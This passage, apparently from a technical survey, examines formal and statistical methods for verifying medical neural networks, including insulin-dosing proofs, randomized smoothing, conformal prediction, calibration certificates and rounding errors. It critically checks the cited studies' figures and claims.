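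The verification covered eight functions and 31 properties and exposed nine bugs. Seven involved invalid pump commands, such as a negative dose. None was in the core dosing calculations, where the researchers had expected most of them. They wrote the app in Swift, and no tool existed to translate Swift into a verification language automatically, so they translated the code into Dafny by hand, line by line. The proofs apply to the Dafny version, and the researchers relied on careful translation and unit tests to ensure that it matched the app.

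One person used the full system to deliver insulin. In a week with the network, his glucose was in range 97.2% of the time and never below 70 mg/dL. When he used the simple controller, it was in range 96.3% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 0.67% of the time. One week from one person is weak evidence that the network helps. The simple controller's command replaced the network's command 27.1% of the time, so the limit was often active. In an October 2025 revision of the paper, Venugopalan and colleagues report that he had since replaced the network with a rule-based model.

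### Reasoning about true glucose

The vancomycin proof treats the measured concentration as exact. If a reading of 15 mg/L could be 10% too low, the true value could be about 16.7 mg/L, and a 500 mg dose would no longer meet the condition. Adding the largest possible error to c would allow for this.

The GlucOS proofs allow for measurement error. Venugopalan and colleagues represented the patient's true glucose and insulin with Dafny's "ghost variables", which exist in the proof but not in the running program. They assumed that the glucose sensor is accurate to within 10% and the pump to within 1%. Larger errors do occur with glucose devices, and the proofs don't cover them.

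They used these variables to verify a check on the patient's physiology. Exercise can make insulin act more strongly than the software predicts. The system therefore compares the predicted change in glucose over 30 minutes with the observed change, and stops insulin if glucose is more than 30 mg/dL lower than predicted. If the discrepancy lasts more than two hours, the system returns control of dosing to the user.

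Sensor error makes this threshold difficult to apply. If glucose is steady at 150 mg/dL, errors of 10% in opposite directions on two readings can produce an apparent fall of 30 mg/dL, enough to reach the threshold. Stopping insulin whenever the true change might have reached the threshold will sometimes be unnecessary, but stopping it only when the change is certain will miss some real ones.

Venugopalan and colleagues state that whenever their check fails, the true values also violate the threshold, which would rule out unnecessary stops. However, their printed formula reduces the newer reading by 10% and increases the older one by 10%, so it should catch nearly every real violation and can also cause unnecessary stops. With steady background insulin, the check fails at any steady reading above 150, when the patient may need more insulin.

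Over 90 days, the check failed 9.0% of the time for the person using the full system, and no failure lasted longer than 65 minutes. The researchers reviewed one week in detail and attributed all five episodes to exercise. The 2024 version gives the threshold as 30 mg/dL per hour and the revision gives it as 60, yet both report 9.0%.

### Monitors that predict hazards

A run-time monitor also sits between the controller and the pump, but it intervenes only when it predicts harm. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) write the monitor's rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. Each rule forbids an action in a certain context. One might forbid raising the insulin rate when glucose is below some level and falling.

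Clinicians and engineers provide the form of the rules, and an optimiser fits the levels to each patient using simulations in which the researchers introduce faults into the controller. In tests with two controllers and 20 patient profiles, the monitor predicted hazards more accurately than several alternatives, but its corrections prevented only 54% of them. The rules are precise, but the fitted levels carry no guarantee for faults that the simulations did not include. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the sensor readings are fault-free.

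*SENTIL* (2026), a newer tool for checking temporal-logic rules, includes sensor noise. It evaluated an insulin pump model on 1,000 simulated days in 4.3 minutes while varying six features of the patient's physiology. The noise had a standard deviation of at most 2 mg/dL, whereas the 10% error in the GlucOS proofs is 18 mg/dL at a reading of 180 mg/dL.

### Replacing software that patients have adapted to

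Even a correct change to dosing software can harm patients. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Screven, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the laboratory that built GlucOS, examines the effects of bug fixes. Users adjust their settings over weeks to suit the software's behaviour. If a bug makes the software underestimate the effect of insulin, users compensate for it, and the same settings can cause an overdose after the bug is fixed. A proof that the new code follows the right formula does not address this risk.

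The researchers therefore correct errors in calculations that have one right answer, such as the amount of insulin still active in the body. In estimates that have no single right answer, such as a person's current sensitivity to insulin, they keep most known bugs and plan to phase them out gradually.

They tested this policy on Trio, an open-source insulin app, by running the old and new versions side by side on data from eight users. The four main functions ran 736,480 times in total, and the two versions gave different results in 0.01% to 1.22% of runs, depending on the function. For active insulin, one bug that dropped some pump records caused 99.7% of the differences.

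Other differences came from rounding. One part of the code leaves the pump's rate unchanged if the new rate is within 20% of the current one. Near that limit, a tiny numerical difference determines whether the rate changes. Screven and colleagues found cases in which the two versions set pump rates that differed by 20% or more, although their calculations were mathematically identical.

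## Statistical guarantees for risk scores and confidence

Exact verification can run out of time on large networks, and it cannot establish calibration, which depends on how often patients turn out to have the disease. Statistical methods estimate such properties from random samples of inputs or patients. Their guarantees can fail with some probability or hold only on average, and most depend on assumptions about where the samples come from.

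### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the network's decision with a vote. The user adds random noise to a patient's data many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most frequent decision. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can move without changing the result. Suppose the noise on every input is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the leading decision has a probability of at least p₁ and every other decision has a probability of at most p₂, the vote stays the same for every input error shorter than

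R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96. With only two decisions, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁).

Suppose a risk model's inputs each have a standard deviation of 1, σ is 0.5, and 9,700 of 10,000 noisy copies set off the alarm. With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least about 96.4%, so R = 0.5 × 1.80 = 0.90. If one standard deviation of potassium is 0.5 mmol/L, the alarm tolerates a potassium error of up to 0.45 mmol/L when all other inputs are exact. But R limits the combined length of all the errors, so if 30 inputs are wrong by the same amount, each can be off by only 0.90 / √30, or 0.16 standard deviations.

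The theorem holds for any network, so the method works for networks of any size. Only the noise is random. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong, so a hospital that issued 10,000 certificates could expect up to ten false ones. Adding copies increases the radius slowly. Even if all the copies agree, 100 copies certify a radius of 1.5σ and 100,000 certify about 3.8σ.

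The certificate applies to the vote, so the hospital must use the vote instead of the original network. The noise also reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report a smoothed network that correctly classified 67% of images on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. For 49% of images, the classification was correct and had a certified radius of at least 0.5. Each certificate took 110 seconds. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the method abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Patients near the decision threshold are the most likely to have close votes, so they get a small radius or no decision.

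A majority vote treats misses and false alarms alike. A more general result that Cohen and colleagues cite lets the user average the risk score itself over the noise. If the average q is below the threshold t, it stays below t for every error shorter than σ × (Φ⁻¹(t) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With σ = 0.5 and t = 0.10, a patient whose average score is 0.05 gets a radius of 0.18. Averaging changes the scores, so developers would have to recheck calibration.

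### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a decision stays correct when the input error comes from a stated distribution. Developers can estimate it by drawing random errors from that distribution and counting how often the decision stays correct. If 20 of 1,000 simulated readings change a patient's correct decision, the estimate is 98%, although the decision is not locally robust.

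The two measures can differ widely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 trained networks. These results are for one design on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 3% of each pixel's range:

| Training | Accuracy | Random changes that left a correct decision correct | Images classified correctly under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0% |
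| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0% |
| Against attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 46.3% |

The average can also hide fragile cases. Under ordinary training, about one in ten correctly classified images became misclassified in more than 1% of the random changes.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that the estimate depends on the assumed distribution, which developers rarely know. They therefore search for the distribution that gives the lowest estimate. For one CIFAR-10 network with larger input changes, robustness was 97% under uniform noise, 76% under the least favourable distribution they found, and 0% under attack.

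The true minimum is below 76%, because a simpler search that did not use the image found 73%. The search that found 76% could adapt the distribution to each image, which can only lower the minimum. If it could use any distribution, it would put all the probability on one harmful change for each image, and the result would equal the worst case.

A verifier can remove the sampling error, but its result still depends on the assumed distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) splits the input set into pieces and adds up the probability of those that are certainly safe or certainly unsafe. In the earlier preimage example, if every input is equally likely, this method puts the probability of an alarm between 30% and 87% before any splitting and at exactly 65% after two splits.

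The problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, whereas ordinary verification only has to determine whether one exists. Even so, Boetius and colleagues cut the average time on a set of ACAS Xu problems from 33 minutes with an earlier tool to 21 seconds.

### Likely perturbations and the worst one

In July 2026, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argued that the worst case may be unrepresentative of medical practice and that probabilistic robustness is a more practical measure. They tested two standard networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, of which 7,180 are for testing. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the clean images correctly. The networks' probabilistic robustness was much lower for several common faults:

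| Fault | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Image too bright | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Image too dark | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Altered colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

The study used the protocol from *PRBench*, which counts only images that the network first classified correctly. ResNet-18's overall accuracy under motion blur would therefore be about 36%, excluding any images that it first misclassified but classified correctly once they were blurred.

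These figures are a good reason to test medical networks on realistic faults. A proof that covers only tiny pixel changes doesn't apply to a blurred slide, because blur changes many pixels by a large amount. But the study didn't measure worst-case results, so it doesn't show that the average is a better measure than the worst case.

Other arguments also favor the average. A worst-case proof can fail because of a combination of errors that no instrument would produce. Ordinary image networks all score close to zero under strong attacks, so worst-case scores hardly distinguish between them. The cost formula for setting a threshold already weights outcomes by their probability.

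The main argument for worst-case guarantees is that errors can persist, as in glucose readings, so repeating the measurement can lead to the same wrong decision. Small probabilities also add up. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a robustness of 99% still allows about three changed decisions a day.

For a risk model with a few dozen inputs, a verifier can often determine the worst case in seconds, so developers should try verification first. If the proof fails, measuring probabilistic robustness shows whether the harmful errors are common or rare. For a large image network, tests on realistic faults are more informative than a proof about imperceptible ones. *PRBench* reports that training against attacks usually improves both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, but in the example above it lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points.

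### Conformal prediction

Smoothing and probabilistic robustness concern changes to the input. Conformal prediction instead deals with errors in the diagnosis. It returns a set of possible diagnoses that is large enough to include the right one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. The most common version works as follows:

1. Developers set aside n patients with known diagnoses, called the calibration set, whom they did not use for training.
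2. For each of these patients, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. They sort the results from lowest to highest and use the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as a cut-off.
4. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis for which 1 minus the model's probability is at or below the cut-off.

The guarantee assumes that the new patient and the calibration set are both drawn at random from the same population, but it doesn't require the model to be accurate.

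In a yes-or-no task, the useful answers are "sick", "healthy" and "both", and a doctor can treat "both" like a referral band. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) point out that very different systems can reach 90% coverage. One might give a single correct answer for 80% of patients, "both" for 10% and a wrong answer for 10%, while another might give "both" for 90% and a wrong answer for the other 10%.

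Coverage is an average over patients, so it guarantees nothing for a particular patient near the threshold. If 5% of patients have a disease, answering "healthy" every time gives 95% coverage and misses every case. In Mehrtens and colleagues' test on seven skin conditions, overall coverage met the target, but coverage was too low for melanoma and too high for harmless moles.

The guarantee also failed when the population changed. On tissue slides, coverage fell below the target for two hospitals whose images were not in the training data, and again when the proportion of tumour images changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage.

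Calibrating each patient group separately can help, but requires enough patients in every group. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that a standard method gave too little coverage in 44% of high-risk subgroups in Alzheimer's prediction. According to *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), several methods improve coverage for sensitive groups but produce much larger, less informative prediction sets.

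The guarantee averages over many possible calibration sets, but hospitals usually calibrate only once. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured how coverage varies between calibrations on images of colon tissue. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, 19% of calibrations gave less than 85% coverage. This is expected, because with ten cases the cut-off is the highest of the ten values, and the chance that all ten fall within the lowest 85% of the population is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 200 cases, the shortfall disappeared.

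Conformal prediction can also use results from a verifier. *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* (Luo, Bao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that does this to restore coverage under attack. In principle, the verifier can find an upper bound on each diagnosis's probability over all measurement errors up to a given size, and the prediction set can include every diagnosis whose bound meets the cut-off. Coverage then holds under any error up to that size, but still only on average over patients.

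### Calibration under perturbation

The cost formula for a threshold assumes calibrated probabilities. If an input error changes a patient's predicted risk from 0.05 to 0.30, the most likely class is still "healthy", but a clinic with a threshold of 0.1 would act differently.

Researchers often measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

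*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attack can severely worsen calibration without changing any predicted class. On ImageNet, small pixel changes raised one network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. In a similar test, the error of a network trained to resist attacks rose from 9.0% to 13.5%.

The guarantee limits how high the Brier score can be. This score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Randomized smoothing first certifies that the predicted class stays the same and that its confidence remains between a lower limit, l, and an upper limit, u. The Brier score is then highest when the confidence is l for every correct prediction and u for every wrong one. For example, if one correct prediction's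 confidence can vary from 0.7 to 0.9 and one wrong prediction's from 0.5 to 0.6, the score for the two is at most (0.3² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.225.

The worst expected calibration error is harder to find, because a change in confidence can move a case into another bin. Emde and colleagues use a solver that may return a value below the maximum, so they call this certificate approximate.

### CalCErt's bound for each confidence bin

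Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to bound miscalibration in medical images without smoothing or retraining the network. For each confidence bin, they claim that no input change of length R or less can raise the miscalibration above

observed miscalibration + √(ln(2/α) / (2m)) + L × R.

The middle term allows for sampling error. In it, m is the number of validation images in the bin and α, set at 0.05, is the accepted chance of failure. L is the steepest slope of the confidence at any of those images. For a bin with 200 images, an average confidence of 0.85, an accuracy of 0.82, L = 0.2 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.096 + 0.02 = 0.146.

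The bound leaves out images whose confidence is within L × R of the edge of a bin, because a small change could move them into the next bin. In a two-class model with a bin edge at 0.5, the excluded images include those of the patients closest to the decision threshold.

The tests covered 11 medical image tasks, four networks and five kinds of perturbation, one of them random noise and the others attacks, all with R = 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of this length could alter one pixel by a tenth of its range, or 100 pixels by a hundredth each. Eight tasks had familiar test data. In the other three, the test images differed from the training images. Some of the results were:

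| Network and data | Bins where the bound held, random noise | Bins where the bound held, attacks | Average distance between bound and measured miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest vision transformer, familiar | 99% | 91–98% | 0.32–0.45 |
| Medium vision transformer, familiar | 98% | 90–98% | 0.39–0.50 |
| ResNet-18, familiar | 99% | 95% | 0.44–0.59 |
| ResNet-18, shifted | 57% | 23–50% | 0.17–0.32 |

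For the vision transformers, the bound often held in at least 60% of bins on shifted data, and in the best case it held in 93%. Fillioux and colleagues attribute the apparently tighter bounds under shift to the mismatch between the validation and test data, and don't consider them an advantage.

Loose bounds partly explain the high success rate on familiar data. A bound of 0.3 would allow a bin with 85% confidence to be only 55% accurate, which is too wide a range for setting a treatment threshold. The two comparison methods succeeded in only 34% to 48% of bins on familiar data with the vision transformers. Their bound was the miscalibration measured on perturbed validation images, with no allowance for sampling error, so frequent failures were likely even without a shift.

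### Why the CalCErt bound is not a proof

Fillioux and colleagues estimate L from the gradient, the slope at the image itself, which they acknowledge is an approximation. The slope can be much steeper a short distance away. In the one-input network used earlier to explain bounds, the gradient is zero at x = −0.1, but moving x from −0.1 to 0.4 lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4. A proof would need an upper limit on the slope throughout the perturbation range, for new patients as well as the validation images.

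The sampling term has a separate problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far accuracy in a random sample is likely to be from accuracy in the population. Fillioux and colleagues use the inequality to limit the difference between accuracy on clean and perturbed images, but that difference is not a sampling error and may remain large however many images the developers collect.

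A three-class example shows how the bound can fail even if L is exact. Suppose a bin contains 100 images to which the network gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11, and 45 of the predictions are correct. The observed miscalibration is zero, so if L is 0.1, the bound is 0 + 0.136 + 0.01 = 0.146. A perturbation can swap the top two probabilities on the 45 correct images. The network's confidence is still 0.45, but its accuracy falls to zero, so the true miscalibration is 0.45.

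A valid limit on the slope would prevent the predicted class from changing in bins entirely above 0.5, because another class can overtake it only if the top probability first falls to 0.5 or below. The accuracy on those images could not change, so Hoeffding's inequality would need to cover only sampling error. Emde and colleagues avoid the problem in every bin by certifying the predicted class first.

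Fillioux and colleagues also replace the separate sampling term for each bin with a single term for all bins, because some bins contain very few images. A bin with 20 images needs an allowance of 0.30, while a term based on 1,000 images would be 0.04. The reported results are therefore useful evidence about the tested perturbations, but they do not guarantee calibration under every perturbation of the stated size.

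### Using proofs to tighten a test result

Hoeffding's inequality can be used to limit how far a model's true error rate may exceed its error rate in a test, a limit called a generalisation bound. If a network is wrong for 5 of 100 randomly chosen patients, its true error rate is at most 5% + √(ln(1/0.05) / 200), or about 17%, with 95% confidence.

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, tighten this bound using proofs that the network is correct throughout a region, since only patients outside that region can then contribute errors. In their example, which also has 100 test patients and a 5% error rate, a proven region containing 21% of the population cuts the chance that the original bound fails from 5% to about 2.5%. If the chance of failure is instead kept at 5%, the allowance above the observed error rate shrinks from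 about 12 to 11 percentage points. Testing about 25 more patients would have the same effect.

The paper understates how much a larger test set helps. It says that halving the allowance requires 4,300% more test cases, but its formula gives 300% more, or four times as many in total.

The method also requires the decisions in the region to be correct, not just stable. Near a threshold, patients with almost identical measurements can have different outcomes, so no single decision is right for all of them. Developers must also estimate how much of the population the verified region contains. Walker and Lomuscio show how to do this with a separate sample of patients. This slightly raises the chance of failure, and they leave practical use to future work. When a network has dozens of inputs, the small regions around individual patients that verifiers usually check may contain almost none of the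 population.

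## What proofs leave uncovered in medical systems

A proof applies to one network, one input set and one property. In a hospital, the network runs on particular hardware with data from local instruments, and the software and patient population change over time. A correct proof may therefore cover little of what happens there.

### Pixel noise and brightness

Most robustness proofs for images let every pixel vary independently within a small range. A change in X-ray exposure instead makes the whole image brighter or darker. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, compared the two kinds of change on two sets of 28 × 28 pixel images. One set was chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and the other was skin lesions in seven classes. For each set they trained a small fully connected network and a small convolutional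 network, which slides filters across the image.

Each test ran both Marabou and α,β-CROWN on 20 correctly classified images. Of the 640 runs, 416 proved robustness, 145 found counterexamples and 79 returned unknown. The convolutional network for skin images accounted for 57 of the unknown results. The few cases that neither tool could decide seemed to lie near decision boundaries, where verification is hardest.

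Each table cell shows the number of robust results, counterexamples and unknowns from 40 runs. Sizes are measured in steps on the usual 0 to 255 intensity scale, so a shift of 10 is about 4% of the range. The two noise sizes were 1 and 3 for chest images, and 3 and 5 for skin images.

| Images and network | Smaller noise | Larger noise | Brightness shift of 5 | Brightness shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
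| Chest, fully connected | 40 / 0 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 0 | 30 / 10 / 0 |
| Chest, convolutional | 40 / 0 / 0 | 38 / 1 / 1 | 31 / 4 / 5 | 6 / 19 / 15 |
| Skin, fully connected | 38 / 2 / 0 | 34 / 6 / 0 | 33 / 7 / 0 | 26 / 13 / 1 |
| Skin, convolutional | 20 / 10 / 10 | 4 / 14 / 22 | 8 / 21 / 11 | 0 / 26 / 14 |

Brightness shifts produced 106 counterexamples and noise produced 39. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures, but the shifts were also larger than the noise. Shifts of 10 produced 68 of the 106 counterexamples, and no noise test went beyond 5.

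Noise cannot be safer than a shift of the same size. A shift of up to 5 changes every pixel value by the same amount, so every shifted image is also in the noise set of size 5, and any counterexample for the shift is also one for the noise. The tests used equal sizes only on skin images, where shifts of 5 gave 28 counterexamples and noise of 5 gave 20. For the convolutional network, the noise tests left 22 runs undecided, which probably include the missing counterexamples. The fully connected network had no undecided runs, yet it had seven counterexamples for shifts and six for noise, so either the two tests used different images or one of the results is wrong.

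The counts also conflict with other reported results. Each tool ran once on each image, and the researchers report that the tools never disagreed when both reached a verdict. Without unknowns, the counts should therefore be even numbers, but the fully connected skin network has 33 and 7 for shifts of 5. The researchers' comparison of the tools also implies totals of 406, 160 and 74 instead of 416, 145 and 79. These differences are too small to affect the overall pattern.

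The experiment shows that a proof covering slight noise does not cover plausible differences in exposure. The convolutional network for chest images was robust in 38 of 40 runs with noise of 3, but in only 6 with shifts of 10. Its training images already included random brightness and contrast changes of about 4%.

Verifying brightness directly should also be easier, because one number, β, describes the whole change, whereas noise has a separate value for each of 784 pixels. Standard tools require an independent range for each input, so a developer can add a layer in front of the network that takes β as its only input and produces the shifted image. ReLUs can keep each pixel value v between 0 and 1 by computing max(0, v) − max(0, v − 1). The verifier can then split the range of β into small pieces, which is practical with a single input.

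VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the NNV toolbox, applies the same idea to other scanner effects. It covers contrast changes and the bias field in MRI (a gradual variation in brightness across a scan), and it includes three-dimensional images.

Pixel noise is still useful in training. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied networks for five medical image tasks from the collection that supplied the chest and skin images. Networks trained to resist small pixel changes lost accuracy on familiar data but performed markedly better under other conditions.

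### Organ segmentation

A segmentation network labels every point of a scan, for example as kidney or background, so one verification query covers thousands of labels. In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, Stuart and Duggirala (2025) verified a kidney network on three scans, after shrinking each from 128 × 128 × 128 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) to 32 × 32 × 32. The network still performs about 460,000 ReLU operations, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

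In one study of kidney scans, fragility is the number of voxels whose label can change divided by the number labelled as kidney. In one test, setting a block of 27 voxels, less than 0.1% of the scan, to an intensity between 100 and 102 changed the labels of 14 to 39 voxels, a fragility of 0.17 to 0.28. The three calculations took between 18 hours and almost a week. With a block of 125 voxels, none finished within a week.

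Another test simulated beam hardening, an X-ray artefact that makes the centre of a scan too dark. The fragility reached 0.33 for one scan, but the input set covered only a central loss of 50 to 51 intensity units. Running the network once on a scan darkened by 50 units would have revealed nearly the same failure in moments. Widening the range to 50 to 150 units and including more of the scan made the computer run out of memory.

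Stuart and Duggirala aim to verify scans of 512 × 512 × 512 voxels, which have 4,096 times as many voxels as their current scans. They estimate that this would require at least a thousandfold gain in efficiency. They also could not run α,β-CROWN on their network, and the tool's developers confirmed that they had not tested it on three-dimensional inputs.

Verifying two-dimensional segmentation networks can also take too much memory. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) reports that α,β-CROWN and NNV both ran out of memory on segmentation networks, including medical ones, when the input changes were large. The paper offers a probabilistic guarantee instead.

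### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

A robustness query assumes that the correct answer is the same throughout the input set. If a change within that set makes a handwritten 0 look like a 6, "6" is a reasonable answer, but the verifier still reports a counterexample.

*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues) estimates how often the network's answer to a counterexample is actually acceptable, using images of digits and the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Experts could not review every counterexample, so the researchers used a panel of other networks, nine for digits and thirteen for photographs, and accepted any label that about 30% of the panel chose. The panel accepted the tested network's answer in 6.9% of the counterexamples for one digit network and 1.95% for one photograph network.

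The researchers then checked the panel's verdicts on these counterexamples by hand. By their counts, the answers were acceptable for 79 of 695 digit counterexamples, or 11.4%, although they report 12.86%. For photographs, the figure was 35 of 615, or 5.7%. Most of the counterexamples were therefore real errors.

A verifier can also limit its search to answers that the panel rejects for the original image. Among 993 digit images, this raised the number of proofs from 294 to 307, so allowing for ambiguous images made the network look only slightly more robust.

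These datasets are not medical, and ambiguous cases may be more common near a clinical threshold. Two dermatologists may reasonably disagree about whether a borderline image shows a harmless mole or an early melanoma. Clinicians should make these judgments rather than a panel of networks, because networks trained on similar data may share the fault that the verifier found.

### Models too large to verify

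The fully connected network for chest X-rays has about 117,000 parameters, while ResNet-50, the larger of the two networks that Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao tested on tissue images, has about 24 million. The 138-million-parameter network in the 2026 competition showed that size alone does not rule out verification, but larger input changes make proofs much harder.

Medical language models are far beyond this range. Med-PaLM, which Google presented in 2022 for answering medical questions, had 540 billion parameters, about seven million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the 2026 verification competition.

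Language models are also hard to verify for reasons besides size. They write one word fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes input for the next, so a proof about a full answer must cover hundreds of runs of the network. If each word in a 50-word question has four possible wordings, the question has about 10³⁰ versions. Nobody has a formula for "this advice is safe". The sentence filters in the competition avoid most of these difficulties because another program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only the small network that takes those numbers as input.

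A hospital can still use a verified program to check the output of an unverified model, as GlucOS does with insulin. If a language model proposes a dose, a short program can reject it if it exceeds a fixed limit, however large the model is. This works for numbers and fixed lists of permitted actions, but it cannot check a written explanation of why a patient doesn't need a scan.

Another possibility is to build networks that are easier to verify. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, take a trained network and make as many of its weights as possible zero, or close to it, one layer at a time. Three conditions must hold for every patient sample in a validation set:

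1. Each unit in the layer stays close to its original value.
2. Units that were on stay on, and units that were off stay off.
3. The network's decision stays the same.

The second condition makes the problem linear, so a standard solver can handle it. Having fewer weights tightens the verifier's bounds because less approximation error builds up from layer to layer.

Baninajjar and colleagues applied the method to small networks that detect epileptic seizures from brain signals and abnormal heartbeats from heart signals, with a separate network for each patient. Accuracy stayed similar, and the number of samples that a verifier could prove robust rose up to 24-fold for seizures and 34-fold for heartbeats. A 24-fold rise implies that the verifier could originally prove at most about 4% of the seizure samples, and a 34-fold rise implies at most about 3% of the heartbeats. The method is most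 attractive for wearable devices, which need small networks anyway.

Certifying a network by bounding how fast its output can change also scales well, because each patient requires only a quick comparison. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) notes that researchers have extended this method to models with a billion parameters. The method proves robustness but not properties such as monotonicity.

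Few groups build general verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams. Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition.

### Rounding and hardware

Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting first gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1. The order in a real system can depend on the processor, the software library and how many patients' data the system processes at once.

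In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find inputs that broke the guarantees of two verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently on different computers. A hidden unit calculates a sum whose result varies between computers, and that result can switch on a backdoor that makes the network misclassify almost everything.

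One of the researchers' networks classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in groups of ten. The researchers tested ten combinations of verifier and settings, and all ten missed both the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest backdoor triggered by the order of addition, although none of the eight deployment environments they tried activated the latter.

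These networks were sabotaged, so the results don't show how often rounding changes an ordinary network's decisions. They matter most to a hospital that can't fully trust its model's supplier. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order and precision of every operation in the deployed system and making the verifier follow them exactly. *TAO* (2025) describes existing systems that make results reproducible but are considerably slower and require considerably more engineering work.

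Tobler and colleagues removed rounding from the certifier by using exact fractions. The usual method for calculating how much each layer can stretch an input difference approaches the true value from below, so its result may be too low. They chose a method that approaches it from above and proved in Dafny that the result is never too low. The calculation took 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. The certifier approved 95.74% of digits, compared with 95.76% for the earlier, unverified program. But the proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

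Murray, one of the certifier's creators, tested whether that assumption matters. Rounding overturned some certified decisions, but only for input changes of about 0.000002 or less. For changes of the normal size, 0.3 for digits, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

Murray then altered the networks by adding 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic but leaves large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered digit network was still 98.33% accurate. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but Murray changed the decision for 24 of those approved without exceeding the certified limit. For CIFAR-10, the same attack broke 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

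Murray's solution is to require a larger margin:

margin > L × ε + allowance for rounding,

where L limits how fast the margin can change and ε is the input error. The allowance covers every input within ε of the patient's. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment shows how large the values inside it become, which allows a smaller allowance. These are the shares of test cases certified:

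| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding allowance | With measurements from a 64-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle collisions | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The particle network, with 28 measurements and two classes, is the closest to a clinical risk model. It loses little once the measurements are available. Murray also reduced the preliminary calculation for CIFAR-10 from tens of hours to about 20 seconds.

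The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and it does not yet cover processors that merge several operations into one. Murray checked the mathematics in Rocq, with extensive help from Claude Code and ChatGPT, but the Python program that applies it has no correctness proof. Tobler and colleagues' certifier has verified code but ignores rounding in the network.

For an ordinary risk model in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors are so small that proving a slightly stricter limit will usually cover them.

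### Preprocessing and missing values

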